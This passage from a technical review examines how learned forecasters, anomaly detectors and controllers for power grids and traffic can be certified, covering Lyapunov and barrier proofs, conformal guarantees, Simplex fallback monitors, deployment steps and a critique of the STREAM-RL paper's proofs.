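| Epidemic on a network | 10 | V falls throughout a box | All infection levels from 0 to 1 | 77 seconds |

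Verifying small systems has become much faster. Li and colleagues verified the two-variable systems in about 4 seconds each, while an older solver, dReal, took between 2 minutes and 11 hours. Yarbrough and colleagues verified the robot arm in 143 seconds, excluding training time, while two leading verifiers could not do so within an hour. A new technique in one of those two verifiers can cut the time for Lyapunov problems by more than half, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025).

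The number of variables poorly predicts how hard a system is to verify. The epidemic model's ten-variable V needed only 107 flat pieces, compared with 3,010 for the robot arm, though the epidemic model has no learned controller. For the reason given above, the check by Yarbrough and colleagues supports stability only in a level set inside the box, although they describe their systems as stable throughout it. Li and colleagues could support the stability of a drone with 12 state variables only with simulations. More than a million sampled trajectories converged, but longer searches often still found counterexamples to the certificate.

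These sizes are far below those of a power grid, where a model with ten generators already has about 20 state variables. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) verified a learned V for two generators but tested its ten-variable example only numerically. An earlier MIT method stabilised a simulated drone, a pendulum and a vehicle. Scalability is still the key bottleneck, as the outside expert Sicun Gao described it in Mobility Engineering Tech's *Creating and Verifying Stable AI-Controlled Systems in a Rigorous, Flexible Way*.

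Methods that handle larger systems have other limitations. *SCORE* (2026) reports certifying a system with 500 state variables, but the certificate is statistical, and the system is linear, so engineers could prove its stability directly from the eigenvalues of its matrix. *Compositional and Equilibrium-Free Stability Certification for Power Systems* (2025) checks one condition for each device and another for the network that joins them, and demonstrates this on modified test grids with up to 118 nodes. Its certificates are not learned, but dividing the problem this way looks like the most promising route for learned controllers on large grids, because a verifier would only have to handle one device at a time.

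### NP-completeness and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Each ReLU neuron is either on or off, so a network with n of them has up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that finding an input that violates a given property of such a network is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly, but a method that always found one quickly would also solve every other problem in NP quickly. Yarbrough and colleagues proved the corresponding result for Lyapunov functions, that confirming there are no counterexamples is co-NP-complete.

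They conclude that their method takes exponential time in the worst case. Many researchers have concluded more broadly from NP-completeness that every exact verifier must take exponential time. That conclusion also assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete logic problem, needs time exponential in the number of variables. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow (October 2026) describes in "The Exponential Time Refutation". Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, and Anthropic (October 2026) published its own refutation in "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT".

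Researchers therefore no longer have good reason to rule out an exact verifier that beats exponential time, and a supplier cannot cite the hypothesis as proof that verification is hopeless. Little else changes for an operator, because verifying ReLU networks is still NP-complete. If P does not equal NP, which is still an open question, no verifier can be fast on every network.

A subexponential algorithm can still be far too slow. For a network of 1,000 neurons, a run time of 2 to the power n/log₂ n means about 10³⁰ steps. Translating a verification problem into 3-SAT can also add so many variables that the gain disappears. The refutation does not reduce the number of boxes that a verifier needs to cover a state space with ten or twenty continuous variables. Certificates that engineers have already verified remain valid, because none of them relied on the hypothesis.

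### What can make a correct proof fail in practice

The most serious weakness of these proofs is that they rely on a model of the plant. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* treats the difference between model and plant as a disturbance of limited size, and stresses that this does not certify an unknown plant. The guarantee holds only if the actual difference stays within that limit, whether the limit comes from physics or from a statistical bound on measured errors.

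In the generator example, suppose the model's power balance may be wrong by up to 1 per cent of the rating. With the same damping and controller as before, V is certain to fall only while the frequency deviation exceeds 0.15 radians per second, or 0.024 hertz. Within that band, the error can add energy to the system. A band this narrow is harmless here, but an error of 30 per cent would widen it to 0.72 hertz.

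Delays enlarge the state because the system's future behavior depends on everything the controller measured during the last τ seconds. The Razumikhin condition, a standard remedy, requires V to fall only when its present value is high compared with its recent values. *Neural Vector Lyapunov-Razumikhin Certificates for Delayed Interconnected Systems* (2026) applies the idea to neural certificates.

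The generator's proof still holds under saturation, the limit on how much power a device can deliver, because clipping u(ω) does not change its sign. But saturation can prevent a controller from stabilising a plant that is unstable without control. For example, if dx/dt = x + u, the controller u = −2x stabilises the plant from any starting state when u is unlimited. If |u| ≤ 1, no controller can return the plant to x = 0 once x is above 1.

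Discrete switching makes stability harder to prove, because when a line trips, the plant has new equations and often a new equilibrium. If the loss of a line reduces Pmax from 1 to 0.7, the generator's critical energy drops from 0.685 to 0.205, and an engineer who keeps using the old level set will greatly overestimate the region of attraction. Repeated switching can also destabilise a plant that is stable in every configuration. If V can triple at each switch and otherwise shrinks exponentially with a time constant of 2 seconds, the proof requires at least 2.2 seconds between switches. Handing over to a simpler, separately verified fallback controller also counts as a switch.

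Near x*, both V and its rate of change approach zero, and rounding errors prevent the verifier from distinguishing a tiny negative number from a tiny positive one. Verifiers therefore leave out a small neighbourhood of x*. Yarbrough and colleagues reduced its radius to 10⁻⁶, compared with 10⁻⁴ to 0.1 for the methods they tested against. Ledesma Martin and Pauli point out that such a proof gives only practical stability, meaning the plant ends up close to x* but may not converge to it. Li and colleagues handle this well by leaving out a level set of V, so that trajectories provably enter that set and stay there.

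Rounding can also produce false proofs. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) presents inputs that violate properties a verifier had supposedly proved. Engineers can guard against this by requiring V to fall by a clear margin and verifying the network in the same number format the deployed controller uses.

### Limits on the way back

A stable plant can still do damage before it settles. In the generator example, the level set with an energy of 0.685 includes frequency deviations of up to 1.04 hertz, while the European system operation rules set a maximum of 0.8 hertz for continental Europe. A generator could exceed that limit and still return to equilibrium, as the theorem guarantees. In a water network, a pressure surge can burst a pipe before the pressure settles.

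Ruling this out is the task of a barrier function B. For some level c, it must satisfy three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ c for every permitted starting state;
- B(x) > c for every forbidden state;
- if B(x) ≤ c now, it is still at most c after the next step.

A barrier function proves that a trajectory from a permitted start can never reach a forbidden state. A Lyapunov function can sometimes prove this too, but for a smaller set of permitted starts. A deviation of 0.8 hertz corresponds to a kinetic energy of 0.40, so if the generator starts in the valley with V below 0.40, it always stays within the limit. A barrier function does not prove that the plant returns to x*, however, so the voltage could stay just inside its limit for ever.

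Safety can be easier to verify than stability in large systems. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, study systems in which raising one variable never lowers any variable later. If the forbidden states are those where some variable is too high, the worst case in each box of states is its upper corner. Under some conditions on how the boxes are chosen, the number of simulator runs then grows only in proportion to the number of variables. For a road network with 1,000 variables, they certified in 542 seconds that if traffic density started at 5 or less in every section, it would not exceed 40 in any section. They also certified the safety of 13,659 linked oscillators, arranged like the nodes of a large European grid model, in 787 seconds.

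The oscillator model has an angle at each node but no frequency and therefore no inertia. In the swing equation, a larger angle slows the generator and can later reduce the angle, which violates the method's basic assumption. Alavi and colleagues note that engineers can embed any plant in a larger one that satisfies the assumption, but the resulting bounds can be too loose to be useful. For now, the result is better evidence for traffic than for power grids.

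### How grid codes test stability

Grid codes, the technical rules for connecting to and operating a grid, rely on tests and simulations. The 2016 European regulation on generators requires large power stations to stay connected through a nearby short circuit if the protection clears it within a time limit, which the grid operator sets between 0.14 and 0.25 seconds. Owners show compliance by testing the equipment and simulating it with a validated model. The system operation rules require each grid operator to assess dynamic stability at least once a year, which in practice means simulating a list of faults.

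The energy function can be used directly to determine whether the generator stays in synchronism after a short circuit. While the fault lasts, no power flows out and the turbine speeds the generator up. Without damping or control, V reaches the critical value of 0.685 after about 0.33 seconds, when the angle is about 80 degrees. If the protection clears the fault sooner and the network returns to its earlier state, the generator stays in synchronism, so it would pass even the 0.25-second test.

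Simulations can include line losses, voltage regulators, delays and protection settings, which most Lyapunov proofs leave out. They also show how far the frequency swings and how quickly it settles, whereas a Lyapunov certificate can be valid even if V falls too slowly for it to be of much practical use. But a simulation covers only the faults and starting states that engineers choose to test. For a conventional controller with a simple response, they can usually guess which cases are worst. A neural network can respond well to every tested case and badly to one in between, as the unrestricted frequency controller did after training successfully.

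A buyer should therefore ask for the grid code's simulations with the learned controller included, and for a certificate that covers the starting states between the simulated ones. The simulations also test the plant model used in the certificate. If the Lyapunov function V rises during a detailed simulation that starts inside the certified region, the plant model is too simple for that case.

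## Combining the guarantees and deciding on deployment

An operator could have a forecaster with 99 per cent coverage, a detector with a false discovery rate (FDR) below 10 per cent and a controller with a valid Lyapunov certificate, and still run an unsafe grid. Each guarantee concerns a different property, and each can depend on conditions that the other components have to meet.

### Why the guarantees do not add up

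Coverage is measured over half-hours and the FDR over alarms, while a Lyapunov certificate applies to the trajectories of a model. To bound the chance of an accident, an engineer has to convert all three into probabilities of harmful events. Coverage is already such a probability, but the FDR is not, because it leaves out missed faults.

Suppose the controller's proof applies in a given hour if the imbalance stays within the forecast range, the plant model's error stays within a bound, and no faulty frequency reading goes undetected. The imbalance leaves its range in at most 1 per cent of hours, and the model error exceeds its bound in at most 5 per cent. A frequency sensor fails in 1 per cent of hours and the detector misses 5 per cent of these faults, so a fault goes undetected in 0.05 per cent of hours. The chance that the proof does not apply is then at most 1 + 5 + 0.05, or 6.05 per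 cent. The 0.05 depends on the detector's miss rate, which FDR control does not bound.

The dependence can also be circular. The controller's actions can shift the data distribution enough to invalidate the calibration of both the forecaster and the detector, and conditions that the controller's proof relied on then no longer hold.

Engineers can break this circular dependence by giving each component a contract that states what it must deliver and what it may assume about the others. If each guarantee for the next time step relies only on guarantees that the other components have already met, a proof can proceed one step at a time. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) combines such contracts with fallback controllers. With statistical guarantees, however, every step adds to the bound on the probability of failure. If each step adds 1 per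 cent, the bound reaches 100 per cent after 100 steps and no longer provides any assurance.

### Joint coverage over a day

The same addition weakens a forecast for a whole day. By the union bound, the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. For 24 hourly ranges, each with 99 per cent coverage:

P(at least one miss) ≤ 24 × 0.01 = 0.24

The operator can therefore count on only 76 per cent of days being free of misses. This worst case occurs if no two misses fall on the same day. If misses were independent, the figure would be 0.99²⁴, or 79 per cent, and if a miss in one hour always meant a miss in all 24, it would be 99 per cent. For 48 half-hours, the guaranteed figure drops to 52 per cent.

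To reach 99 per cent for the whole day in this way, engineers have to divide the error budget by 24, which leaves about 0.04 per cent for each hour. *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (2022) describes this correction. Each hour then needs at least 2,399 calibration scores (24/0.01 − 1) for its range to be finite. If the forecaster runs once a day and the engineers calibrate each hour separately, collecting these scores takes six and a half years.

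A method that needs less data treats each day as one data point, whose score is the largest of its 24 errors. A day has no misses exactly when its largest error is below the threshold, so the ordinary rank argument applies and 99 days are enough. *Conformalized Kalman Filters for State Estimation with Trustworthy Confidence Regions* (2026) proves both results. The second requires the days to be exchangeable, but the hours within a day can depend on each other in any way.

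Forecast errors usually grow with lead time, so the last hours would determine the threshold and make the ranges for the early hours too wide. Engineers can correct this by dividing each error by its typical size at that lead time. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (2023) instead chooses the weight on each error by optimisation. In its two case studies, the gain over the union bound was larger where the errors had longer tails, because the union bound needs a much higher percentile of each error.

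Joint coverage of 99 per cent still allows a miss on three or four days a year, and those days may all be stormy. *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (2026) aims to construct joint regions that also support coverage in each situation, but the impossibility results for conditional coverage apply to whole days too.

### A statistical bound inside a Lyapunov condition

A Lyapunov proof for an imperfect model needs a limit on the model's error, and engineers seldom know one. Hsu and Tsukamoto (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control*, estimate it from data. They run the plant many times from random starting states, each time for a fixed period, and record the largest error in each run. Conformal prediction turns these scores into a threshold q that the largest error in a new run exceeds with probability at most α. The controller then has to satisfy a stricter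 version of the usual condition:

∇V(x) · f̂(x, u) + ‖∇V(x)‖ · q ≤ −c · V(x)

Here f̂ is the learned model of the plant and c is the required rate of decrease. The term with q is the most that an error of size q can add to the rate of change of V. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − α, V shrinks at least as fast as e^(−ct) throughout the run. A similar condition on a barrier function keeps the plant out of forbidden states.

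| Simulated plant | What the controller must do | Length of run | α | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Return to upright | 5 seconds | 10% | 0.196 |
| Car with cruise control | Keep its distance | 5 seconds | 5% | 0.102 |
| Car near an obstacle | Avoid a collision | 10 seconds | 10% | 0.554 |
| Cart with pole | Return to upright | 5 seconds | 5% | 0.144 |

In all four tests, the controllers with the extra term met their condition and those without it did not. But the tests are too small to confirm the stated probabilities. Thirty cruise-control runs without a failure show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the failure rate is below 9.5 per cent.

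The guarantee also covers only a single run. A minute contains twelve 5-second runs, and at an α of 5 per cent the union bound guarantees only a 40 per cent probability of success in all twelve, even if each starts from a fresh random state. The condition also cannot hold arbitrarily close to x*. It requires the model to predict movement towards lower V at a speed of at least q, however near the state is to x*, so the control input would have to jump as the state crosses x*. The theorem requires a continuous controller, so in practice the controller can only bring the plant to a small neighbourhood of x*.

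The most serious problem is the shift that the new controller causes. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues gave their counterexample for this shift, and their staged method restores the guarantee if engineers can find an upper bound, κ, on how much the model error grows for each unit of extra margin. Suppose the present margin is 0.20, new runs give a threshold of 0.26, and κ is 0.2. The next margin must be 0.275, because raising the margin by 0.075 can raise the error by another 0.015.

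This formula works only if κ is below 1, and the proof that the margins settle near a fixed value needs κ below one third. The calculated bound on κ also grows exponentially with the length of the run. Each stage needs at least 600 runs for 95 per cent safety with 95 per cent confidence. The first stage has no guarantee of its own, so on a real grid it would need other protection.

Ma, Kantaros and Wu (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, put conformal intervals around the learned model's predictions and check whether every state the plant could reach within those intervals is safe. They train the controller to keep all of those states safe for longer. They tested the method in seven simulated settings, including drones and lane following. It gives a probability of staying safe for a limited time, but it does not use a Lyapunov function or prove that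 the plant will return to x*.

### Limiting the departure from a trusted controller

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a policy the operator already trusts. A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. The method estimates how often a new policy would break a limit, using likelihood ratios to weight past decisions made under the trusted policy.

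For example, the trusted policy might have made 1,000 past decisions. In 20 of them it fully discharged a battery, and 2 of those discharges overloaded a line. In the other 980 it took other actions, 4 of which overloaded a line, so its overall overload rate is 0.6 per cent. If a new policy fully discharges the battery in 10 per cent of decisions instead of 2 per cent, each past full discharge gets a weight of 5 and every other action a weight of 0.92. The new policy's estimated overload rate is then 1.4 per cent.

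If engineers made this estimate for many policies and picked the boldest one that looked safe, they would tend to pick one whose risk was underestimated. Prinster and colleagues instead cap how many times more likely the new policy may be than the trusted one to take any given action. They start with a strict cap and loosen it only while every cap tried so far meets the risk limit, after allowing for the finite data.

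The method has been tested on medical question answering, active learning and the design of biological molecules, but a grid poses two further difficulties. A conventional frequency controller always gives the same response to a given deviation, so every other action has a trusted probability of zero and past data contain no evidence about it. The method also assumes a stationary environment, where only the choice of actions changes, but a grid controller's actions affect which situations arise next. The method therefore seems better suited to isolated scheduling decisions than to fast control.

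### Learned safety filters

A safety filter checks each action of an ordinary controller and replaces any that would lead to danger. In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) train a network to estimate how close the plant would come to failure if a learned safety controller took over. They use conformal prediction to measure how overoptimistic these estimates are, and switch to the safety controller when the corrected estimate reaches zero.

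In a simulated overtaking manoeuvre, the ordinary controller crashed or left the road in 46 per cent of 50 trials. Five filters, which differed only in the random start of their training, reduced this to between 2 and 22 per cent. An ensemble of all five reduced it to 4 per cent, close to the best single filter, without the operator needing to know in advance which filter was best.

The most cautious filter performed worst because it switched to its safety controller so early that the controller had to act in states that were rare in its training. Switching earlier is therefore not always safer when the safety controller is itself learned.

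Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge that switching changes the distribution of states, which can invalidate the calibration. They therefore run the finished system from fresh random starts and count failures. Two failures in 50 trials give an upper limit of about 12 per cent on the failure rate, at 95 per cent confidence. This bound is sound, but it provides the same kind of evidence as an ordinary test record.

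### Approving or rejecting a trained controller

Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, deal with the deployment decision itself. The operator first writes a contract that specifies the distribution of operating conditions, the highest acceptable failure rate (5 per cent), the error budget α (10 per cent) and a fallback controller. A candidate controller counts as unsafe if it fails in more than 5 per cent of scenarios from the contract. The method then takes four steps:

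1. It simulates the candidate mainly under conditions near the border between success and failure.
2. A neural network converts the results into a risk score between 0 and 1.
3. Conformal calibration on 500 other controllers, whose failure rates are known from separate simulations, gives a correction for underestimated risk.
4. The method approves the candidate if the score plus the correction is at most 0.05, rejects it if the score alone is higher than that, and otherwise abstains, which leaves the fallback in charge.

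The theorem limits the probability that a candidate is both unsafe and approved:

P(approved and unsafe) ≤ α

An operator about to switch on an approved controller needs a different number, the share of approved controllers that are unsafe. If the method approves 20 of 100 candidates and 10 of those 20 are unsafe, the bound holds even though half of the approved controllers are unsafe. Approving every candidate would also satisfy the bound if no more than 10 per cent of them were unsafe.

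In simulations of a paper machine and a standard chemical plant, 4.4 per cent of the approved controllers were unsafe, compared with 8.6 per cent for the best alternative. The 4.4 per cent rate was measured, not proved, and it rose to 7.2 per cent when conditions departed from the contract by 10 per cent and to 19.4 per cent when they departed by 30 per cent. Continual recalibration reduced the 19.4 per cent to 9.2 per cent. Robust model predictive control, the type of conventional controller used as the fallback, had a rate of 11.2 per cent in the same comparison, so abstaining and using the fallback does not guarantee safety either.

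The proof requires the candidate to be exchangeable with the calibration controllers, which came from 18 training settings with 28 random seeds each. A controller that a supplier selected as the best of a hundred attempts is not exchangeable with them, and Jang and colleagues list such selection among the things that break the guarantee.

Testing one fixed controller directly avoids the problem. If it passes all 59 scenarios drawn independently from the contract, the operator can be 95 per cent confident that it fails in fewer than 5 per cent of the scenarios the contract covers. DEPLOY-RL's search needed an average of 152 simulation runs. The search is still useful for finding where a controller fails, but the direct test gives a clearer answer about the controller proposed for deployment. Both results depend on how accurately the simulator represents the real system.

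### Lyapunov optimisation of queues

Some network papers use Lyapunov's name for a method that does not prove this kind of stability. Lyapunov optimisation manages queues, such as data packets at a server or vehicles at a junction. It takes V = ½Q², where Q is the length of the queue, and chooses actions so that:

E[V(t + 1) − V(t)] ≤ B − c · Q(t)

B and c are positive constants. Averaging this inequality over time shows that the long-run mean queue is at most B/c. With B = 50 and c = 0.5, this bound is 100 vehicles, but the queue can still reach 1,000 in the rush hour and need not settle at any particular length.

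Binucci, Simeone and Banelli (2025) combine this method with threshold updates like those of adaptive conformal inference in *Conformal Lyapunov Optimization*. Their algorithm saves energy in a computing network while keeping the long-run error rate of image analysis within a limit. They call the reliability guarantee deterministic because it holds for any sequence of data, but it still bounds an average over time. A buyer who reads "Lyapunov" in a supplier's document should check whether the theorem bounds an average or proves that the plant's state returns to x*.

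### A monitor and a fallback controller

The main alternative is to prove nothing about the learned controller. In the Simplex architecture, a monitor watches the plant and hands control to a simpler fallback controller before the plant reaches a state from which the fallback could not recover. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this where complete verification is out of reach. Since the proof does not involve the neural network, it remains valid after retraining. Engineers have to prove instead that:

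- the fallback keeps the plant safe from every state in some region, such as its own region of attraction;
- the switching rule always acts while the plant is still in that region;
- the rule allows for the time needed to measure, decide and switch.

The generator with a critical energy of 0.685 shows how these conditions fit together. Let the fallback be a conventional droop controller, which withdraws power in proportion to the frequency deviation. It returns the generator to 30 degrees from any state in the level set below 0.685. Suppose that a hardware limit prevents the learned controller from injecting or withdrawing more than 0.1 of the generator's rating. At worst, it adds energy at a rate of 0.1 · |ω|. In the level set |ω| is at most 6.5 radians per second, so V rises by at most 0.65 per second. The monitor must therefore switch when V reaches:

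0.685 − 0.65 × switching time

The threshold is 0.62 for a switching time of 0.1 seconds and 0.36 for 0.5 seconds. Above about 1.05 seconds, this calculation gives no safe threshold. If the learned controller could inject half of the generator's rating, the longest allowed switching time would be only 0.21 seconds. A tight hardware limit on a learned controller's output therefore makes the rest of the proof much easier.

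#### A test on a microgrid

*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) applies the design to a simulated microgrid with solar panels, a battery and a diesel generator. A neural network controls the voltage at the solar panels' inverter, which must stay within 3 per cent of 480 volts. Wherever a barrier function is positive, a droop controller can provably keep the voltage in that range.

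Every 3.2 milliseconds, the monitor predicts the barrier function's value one step ahead and subtracts a bound on the prediction error. It switches if the result is zero or less, or if any variable could cross its operating limit within one step.

To test the rule, Damare and colleagues used a controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the monitor switched at an average of 492.1 volts, just under the limit of 494.4 and about 9 milliseconds before the voltage would have crossed it. The trained network never triggered a switch in 100 runs, so the rule reduces performance only slightly. The network brought the voltage close to its target in 68 milliseconds on average, compared with 102 for the droop controller.

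The network ran on a distant computer, so its commands arrived one step late. This did not endanger the plant, because the monitor and the fallback ran in the simulator alongside the plant. In the switching test's configuration, the simulator and the equations in the proof differed by at most 0.08 per cent in voltage. That is well below the monitor's average margin of 0.46 per cent, but the error bound in the switching rule does not include this difference.

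#### Where the fallback fails

The safety theorem holds only if the plant starts in a recoverable state. A sudden event can put the plant in a state from which no controller can prevent failure. A generator that passes 30 degrees with a kinetic energy of 0.5 is inside the level set while all lines work. If a line trips at that moment and the critical energy drops to 0.205, the same state has an energy of about 0.52 and is far outside the fallback's proved region. Even a monitor that is working correctly then has no safe switch left to make. To prevent this, the operator has to set the threshold for the network that would remain after the worst single outage, which gives the learned controller less freedom.

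The fallback controller cannot raise the frequency with an empty battery, so the monitor has to track the battery's charge as part of the state. If the monitor and the learned controller use the same frequency sensor, one false reading can cause errors in both. Switching back to the learned controller too early can make control alternate rapidly between the two controllers. Damare and colleagues use a rule of thumb and switch back only when another switch looks unlikely for several steps, but their safety proof does not rely on this rule.

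Engineers disagree about how much to verify in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one approach that relies mainly on proofs about the fallback, the monitor and the switching logic, and another that assumes nothing about the fallback's safety. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) take the second approach in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replacing advance proof with checks during operation. Their examples include neural networks that prevent collisions between aircraft despite occasional unsafe commands. Checking during operation permits a more capable fallback, but each check must finish within the control period and needs an accurate model of the plant. For a frequency controller, a simple fallback proven safe in advance is usually the better choice.

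### Steps for a deployment decision

An operator who has to decide on a learned component can proceed in this order:

1. Name the hazard as a physical event with a consequence. "Customers lose power because the reserve runs out" is a hazard, but "the forecast is inaccurate" is not.
2. Choose the guarantee and the error budget by working back from how often the hazard may occur. If several failures can cause it, the union bound shows how to divide the budget among them. If another device already prevents the harm, a good test record may be enough.
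3. List every assumption, with a check and a person responsible for it. If nobody can check an assumption under some conditions, the component should not run under those conditions.
4. Run the component in shadow mode, where it receives live data and engineers record its outputs without acting on them.
5. Set the triggers for withdrawal before the component goes live, and test the switch to the fallback.
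6. Certify the component again after every retraining and every relevant change to the plant.

Jang and colleagues recommend shadow mode as a supplement to simulation tests. It is nearly a full trial for a forecaster, although winter forecasts can be tested only in winter. For a detector, engineers should inspect a random sample of unflagged readings as well as the alarms.

Shadow mode is least informative for a controller because it does not show how the grid would have responded to the controller's actions. The operator should therefore start by letting the controller use only a small part of its power range, recalibrate on the new data, and then widen the range in stages.

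Repeated certification attempts make it more likely that an unsafe version will pass. If a supplier submits 20 unsafe versions and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. To keep this overall chance at or below 5 per cent, the operator can divide the 5 per cent by the number of planned attempts and use fresh scenarios each time. For 20 attempts, the direct test then requires 117 clean scenarios instead of 59.

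The table applies the steps to the control room, with illustrative figures.

| | Forecaster | Detector | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Reserve runs out and customers lose power | Engineers overlook a real fault among false alarms | Generator loses synchronism |
| Guarantee and budget | 99% coverage, calibrated separately for storms | FDR of 10% for each 15-minute scan, and a miss rate below 5% for known faults | Return to equilibrium from every state in the level set below 0.685 |
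| Main assumption | New errors resemble calibration errors | Normal readings resemble calibration readings | The plant model is accurate and all lines are in service |
| Shadow mode | One year, including a winter | Three months, with inspection of sampled readings | Three months, then a tenth of the power range |
| Withdraw when | 19 of 1,000 half-hours are misses, or forecast weather is outside the calibration range | 19 of 100 scans without a fault raise an alarm | V reaches 0.62, a line trips or measurements arrive late |
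| Fallback | Larger conventional reserve | Fixed alarm limits | Droop controller |
| After retraining | Recompute the scores on data that the new model has not seen | Recompute the scores and repeat the test on known faults | Check again that the output opposes the frequency deviation |

The controller's threshold of 0.62 is based on a switching time of 0.1 seconds, and it must be lower if the operator also wants to allow for the loss of a line.

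## Checking a published system that claims all three guarantees

Operators will often see these guarantees claimed in a supplier's technical paper. STREAM-RL, a traffic system described by Chandra and colleagues, is a useful test case because it claims all three. The test results are good, but the proofs are weak. The long-run coverage claim holds for a different reason from the one given, and the proofs of the other two theorems do not establish them.

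Chandra and colleagues posted the paper on 4 February 2026. They do not appear to have revised it since, or to have released the code, which they promised to do on acceptance. There also appears to be no published reply. The calculations used below to check the proofs are not theirs, although most start from figures in the paper.

### How STREAM-RL works

The main data set records the movements of 10,357 taxis in Beijing. The system divides the city into 293 cells, works in 15-minute steps and has three learned components.

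The forecaster is a neural network that passes information between neighbouring cells. For each cell, it predicts traffic an hour ahead and the typical size σ of its error, and it gives more weight to neighbours with a smaller σ. Split conformal prediction turns the forecasts into ranges, using the error divided by σ as the score. The system groups cells with similar past errors into 15 clusters, and adaptive conformal inference updates a separate threshold for each cluster.

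The detector uses a normalising flow, a neural network that estimates how probable a value is. The flow estimates the probability of each forecast error, divided by σ, given neighbouring cells and the recent past, and an improbable error gets a high anomaly score. The program discards the highest 2 per cent of the calibration scores in case they come from unnoticed incidents. It then calculates conformal p-values and applies the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure with an α of 5 per cent.

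The controller sets traffic signals. Its inputs are the queues, waiting times and throughput at each junction, together with the forecasts, their σ, the p-values and the alarms. A "world model" made up of five neural networks predicts the effect of each action. If an action would not make a learned Lyapunov function fall as required, the program adjusts that action.

A violation occurs when the average queue exceeds 50 vehicles, the longest wait exceeds 120 seconds, or throughput drops below 80 per cent of a baseline. "Safety" in the paper therefore refers to congestion, not collisions. The queue limit applies to the average over 16 junctions, so one junction could have 800 waiting vehicles without breaching that limit if the others were empty.

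### The reported results

Chandra and colleagues tested the forecaster and detector on recorded data. They tested the controller in SUMO, a traffic simulator, on a grid of 16 junctions. An episode is one simulated run.

| Measure | STREAM-RL | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage, with a 90% target | 91.4% | 89.8% to 91.2% for seven other forecasters |
| Relative width of the ranges | 0.43 | 0.48 for the next best |
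| FDR with injected anomalies, with a 5% target | 4.1% | 7.2% with Benjamini–Hochberg |
| FDR on documented incidents | 3.8% | 8.9% with Benjamini–Hochberg |
| Injected anomalies found | 72% | 76% with Benjamini–Hochberg |
| Episodes without a violation | 95.2% | 69% for PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method |

The 91.4 per cent figure is coverage, although the abstract calls it "coverage efficiency". The paper measures efficiency as coverage divided by width, which comes to 2.13.

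Nearly all the forecasters reached 90 per cent coverage, as expected after conformal calibration. This forecaster's ranges were also about 10 per cent narrower than those of the next best, which is better evidence for it. However, the published formula separates the trend from short-term changes by averaging the readings before and after each moment, and in live use the later readings do not exist yet. Unless the program treats the newest readings differently, an operator could not reproduce these narrow ranges.

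### The coverage proof

The coverage theorem concerns the long-run share of misses. It assumes that the dependence between readings τ steps apart is at most C·ρ^τ, where ρ is between 0 and 1, so that dependence fades exponentially. For a cluster with n calibration scores, the appendix derives:

coverage ≥ 1 − α − 2Cnρ/(1 − ρ)

The last term grows with n, so the bound gets worse as engineers collect more calibration data. With 1,000 scores, a C of 1 and a ρ of 0.5, the term is 2,000, and the bound is useless once the amount subtracted reaches 0.9. To limit the loss of coverage to one percentage point, ρ would have to be about 0.000005, which would make the readings practically independent.

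When the appendix combines its steps, it replaces this term, without a derivation, with one that shrinks as n grows. The theorem in the main text has yet another term, which is small because 24 steps, or six hours, separate the calibration data from the test data. But the term in the appendix comes from dependence among the calibration scores, which a gap after the calibration period does not reduce.

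The long-run claim therefore depends only on adaptive conformal inference, whose bound does not depend on the gap or the clusters. For an α of 0.1 and the paper's step size of 0.05, the bound that Gibbs and Candès proved keeps the miss rate within 19/T of the target after T steps. That is one percentage point after 1,900 steps, or about 20 days, but after one day the miss rate could still be almost 30 per cent.

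Some details raise doubts about whether the program follows the published update:

- The appendix prints the update with its sign reversed, so that a miss would narrow the next range and cause more misses. Coverage near 90 per cent suggests that the program has the correct sign.
- With a step size of 0.2, coverage was only 87.8 per cent. Even allowing for outcomes that arrive an hour late, the bound permits this shortfall only in a test shorter than about four days. Either the test was that short or the program departs from the rule, for example by capping αₜ.
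- For all five numbers of clusters tried, the reported size of the smallest cluster equals the average size rounded down. Clustering by past errors would rarely produce such equal groups, so the column probably contains averages.

### The false discovery rate proof

The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure still requires each p-value to be valid on its own, which means the probability that a normal cell has a p-value of t or less must be at most t.

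With 293 cells and an α of 5 per cent, the first threshold is about 0.000027, so the system can flag a single cell on its own only if it has about 36,700 calibration scores. The paper does not give the size of its calibration set. Pooling the scores of all cells would produce enough in about 31 hours, but pooling is valid only if normal scores from different cells, such as a ring road and a side street, are exchangeable. Calibrating each cell separately would take more than a year.

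#### The effect of trimming

The more serious problem is the discarded 2 per cent. Chandra and colleagues prove a lemma that limits a normal cell's probability of a false alarm at threshold t to t + 0.04, and they regard the extra 0.04 as a small error. It would raise the possible false-alarm rate of a single test from 5 to 9 per cent, but it is nearly 1,500 times the first threshold the procedure uses here. Across 293 cells, the lemma allows an average of almost 12 false alarms per step, so it provides no useful limit. The FDR theorem does not follow, because its proof relies on an earlier result for untrimmed scores and the system uses trimmed ones.

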